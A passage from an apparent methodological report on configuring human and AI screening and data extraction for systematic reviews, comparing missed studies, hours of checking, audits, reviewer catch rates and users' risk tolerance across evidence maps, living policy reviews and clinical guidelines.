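Suppose a team rates benefit, severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 for the feature Covidence withheld. It might rate the benefit 2 because the feature saves 18% of the screening, the severity 5, and the likelihood 1 because the feature misses few studies on average. The net score of 1 appears to favour using the feature. If the team rated the likelihood 4 because the feature performs badly in some reviews, the score would be −2. The result depends on whether the team considers the average review or a bad one, and the formula has no separate minimum.

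Multiplying ratings also gives a rare catastrophe (severity 5, likelihood 1) the same score as a constant nuisance (severity 1, likelihood 5). Hours and expected errors avoid this problem because a loss of 100 hours is twice a loss of 50, but a severity of 4 may not be twice as bad as a severity of 2.

A more important weakness when choosing a configuration is that the calculator gives the same score whether a careful reviewer checks every answer or nobody does, because it defines likelihood as the probability that the AI introduces an error. Kandikatla and Radeljić's framework is better here because it rates the consequence of a wrong decision by its severity, its probability and whether someone could detect the error before it does harm. It then combines this rating with how much influence the AI has on the decision. The expected-loss rule goes further by requiring an estimate of how many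 errors people will actually catch.

### Choosing separately for each stage

The time needed to prevent a serious mistake varies between stages, so a team should apply the rule to each stage separately. In the worked example, saving one more study at abstract screening can take more than 20 hours. By contrast, the 30 numbers behind the small meta-analysis in the five-trial example take about 17 minutes to check, at the 34 seconds per value reported for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If 2.5% of the numbers contain major errors and the check catches half of them, correcting one major error takes about 45 minutes of checking on average.

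A team can assign a different loss to each kind of extraction error. The CESAR researchers, for example, will distinguish major errors, which could lead to wrong conclusions if nobody corrects them, from moderate errors and inconsequential differences. For most reviews, weighting errors this way favours checking the few numbers that enter the main analyses much more carefully than the many descriptive fields.

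The choice also depends on how much risk of a wrong answer users will accept. *Trading certainty for speed* (Wagner, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues, 2017) reports the survey behind the 10% tolerance that Marshall and colleagues cite. Of the 556 participants, 325 gave usable answers. They compared a hypothetical systematic review, which would take 18 months and certainly give the right answer, with a rapid review that would take three months and might be wrong. The median acceptable risk was 10% among decision-makers and 6% among guideline developers. Individual answers ranged from 0 to 50%, and the sample was not random, so a team would do better to ask its own users.

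The next table compares those tolerances with three ways of screening. It assumes that each missed study has a 1% or 2% chance of changing the conclusion, independently of the others.

| Screening method | Studies missed | Risk of a changed conclusion at 1% per study | Risk at 2% per study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AIs and a human arbiter, φ = 0.6 | 7.0 | 7% | 13% |
| Human, AI and an arbiter, φ = 0 | 3.8 | 4% | 7% |
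| Human and AI, one vote keeps a record, φ = 0 | 1.0 | 1% | 2% |

At 2% per study, two AIs and an arbiter exceed the decision-makers' limit. Human-AI arbitration meets that limit but not the guideline developers' limit, and the one-vote rule meets both. These assumptions suggest different choices for an evidence map, a living policy review and a clinical guideline.

| Stage | Evidence map | Living policy review | Clinical guideline |
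|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract screening | Two AIs, a human arbiter and a small audit | Human-AI arbitration and a small audit at each update | Human and AI, one vote keeps a record |
| Full-text eligibility | Human-AI collaboration | Human-AI arbitration, if the publisher's rules allow it | Two people, independently |
| Descriptive fields | AI extraction with a sample audit | AI extraction with a sample audit | Human-AI collaboration |
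| Numbers in the main analyses | Usually none | Human-AI collaboration, with a second check of influential trials | A person and an AI extract separately, and another person settles differences |

In an **evidence map**, missing one study among many in a cell does little harm, so a low L is reasonable for most records. *Cost-effectiveness of Microsoft Academic Graph with machine learning for automated study identification* (Shemilt, Arno and colleagues, 2024) compared eight workflows over one month for a living map of COVID-19 research that Britain's health department commissioned. Some workflows aimed to find every eligible article, while others accepted 95% recall.

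The conventional workflow searched two medical databases. The best automated workflow searched a much larger free database, used machine learning to rank the results and had people screen a fixed number of them. The automated workflow found 469 more eligible articles and cost £3,179 less per week. In this case, searching more broadly was worth more than trying to find every relevant record in a narrower search. Microsoft has since closed the larger database, but its successor, OpenAlex, has absorbed the records.

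The main risk for a map is a false gap. Before publishing an empty cell, a person should search the excluded records for studies that belong in it, which takes much less time than rereading all the exclusions. *Using neural networks to support high-quality evidence mapping* describes maps as possible precursors to systematic reviews. Later work built on a map could miss the same studies, so a team that reuses a map's records for a guideline should first screen them again to the guideline's standard.

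**A living policy review.** Policy makers accept some risk in return for speed, but *Paper 2* reports that they still expect rapid reviews to be nearly as valid as systematic ones, and that there are few empirical data to guide the choice of shortcuts. *Fit for purpose* reports interviews with eight people who use or fund reviews. The shortcuts they found most acceptable included limiting the search and having one person screen. The preference for a single screener may need revisiting, because in the worked example one human screener takes 124 hours and misses 20 studies, while an AI alone takes 41 hours and misses 10.

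Regular updates make auditing easier. Rereading 50 random exclusions each month takes 25 minutes and gives the team a sample of 500 after ten months. The results can be pooled only if the model, prompt and criteria stay the same. The team should be more cautious about stopping screening early, since DESTINY still lists the performance of stopping rules in living reviews as an open question.

**For a clinical guideline**, L is probably far above 23.5 hours if a missed trial could change the advice given to thousands of patients. The one-vote rule is then worth the extra full-text reading. Two people should still judge the full texts, partly because Cochrane and some agencies require it for eligibility decisions. The main analyses use few enough numbers that a person can extract them before seeing the AI's answers. The AI can draft the other fields for someone to check, except those that determine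 which patients or treatments the panel will compare.

### When the losses are unknown

The most obvious objection is that a team cannot know what a missed study would have contributed. *Outcome-based Evaluation of Systematic Review Automation* (Kusa, Zuccon and colleagues, 2023) proposes judging screening tools by how much they change a review's results, but warns against using this measure to train them, partly because the effect is known only once the review is finished.

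Their simulation still offers some guidance. They randomly removed publications from 32 Cochrane reviews with 824 numerical results. Removing one publication from each review left 95% of the results unchanged, and removing five left 76%. In both cases, each missing publication changed about 1.2 results, which supports using a constant L for small numbers of missed studies. But the number of results with no remaining data rose from 7 to 80, so the most serious losses grew faster than the number of missing publications.

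A team can also wait to decide whether a person should reread the records that both AIs excluded. It could screen with two AIs and an arbiter, complete a first analysis, and do the rereading only if the result is fragile. A result might count as fragile if it rests on two trials, or if one more trial could move it across the panel's threshold. In the worked example, the rereading takes about 76 hours. If one review in four needs it, it adds an average of 19 hours per review. The team has to define "fragile" in advance, or it may look harder for missing studies only when it dislikes the result.

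### When average performance does not carry over

Both tools and people may perform differently in a new review. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) found that two human workflows and two runs of GPT-5.4 had almost the same recall, between 82.3% and 82.9%, and kept between 42% and 45% of the records. Gemini 3.1 reached 83.9% recall but kept 56.7% of the records. The researchers concluded that performance depended on the complete workflow and could not be inferred from the model alone.

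Those results would change the number of hours needed per additional study in the worked example. If recall and workload were the same on 10,000 records, switching to the Gemini workflow would recover two or three more studies, but someone would have to read between 1,200 and 1,450 more full texts, or roughly 30 to 60 hours of work for each additional study.

The ranking also changes if the AI does badly. The next table lowers every AI's recall to 66%, the level Covidence saw in the worst reviews, and keeps the rest of the example the same.

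| Configuration | Missed at 95% AI recall | Missed at 66% AI recall |
|---|---|---|
| Two AIs and a human arbiter, φ = 0.6 | 7.0 | 54 |
| Monitoring with a 500-record audit | 9.5 | 65 |
| Collaboration, c = 0.5 | 8.8 | 37 |
| Human, AI and an arbiter, φ = 0 | 3.8 | 14 |
| Human and AI, one vote keeps a record, φ = 0 | 1.0 | 7 |

If one review in ten goes this badly, human-AI arbitration takes about 10 extra hours, instead of 21, for each study it catches that two AIs and an arbiter would miss. A team that takes this risk seriously should therefore have humans read more, even if the AI performs very well on average.

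A less time-consuming option is to add a 500-record audit to the two AIs' screening, which raises the total from 30 to about 34 hours. If the AIs' recall has fallen to 66%, the audit has more than a 90% chance of finding at least one missed study. The audit helps only if the team has agreed what to do when it finds one, such as having people screen all the exclusions.

### When the added human check is weak

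Many risk frameworks assign more human control to decisions with higher stakes. Kandikatla and Radeljić recommend ultimate human authority for the highest risks, human approval for medium and medium-high risks, and supervision of an otherwise autonomous AI for lower risks. Covidence likewise requires less of an AI when a reviewer accepts or rejects each suggestion. Both approaches work only if the reviewer catches enough errors, and Kandikatla and Radeljić cite Green's argument that people are often unable to perform the oversight that policies require.

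If a check loses more studies than it saves, no value of L justifies it, and the harm grows as L rises. At a catch rate of 0.3, the reviewer in the example misses 10.8 studies, compared with 10 for the AI alone. If each missed study counts as a loss of 20 hours, her decisions add a loss of 16 hours to the 83 she spends reading abstracts. If each counts as a loss of 1,000 hours, they add 800.

A team should therefore measure the catch rate, for example with planted errors, before relying on a reviewer to make up for a weaker AI. If the rate is low, changing the procedure may help more than asking the reviewer to concentrate. With a catch rate of 0.5, collaboration takes 119 hours and misses 8.8 studies. The reviewer could instead judge each abstract without seeing the AI's answer, with the team keeping any record that either of them votes to include. The team would then miss 4.9 studies, even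 if the reviewer's and the AI's errors have a correlation of 0.3. Reading the extra full texts takes about 32 hours, or roughly eight hours for each additional study found.
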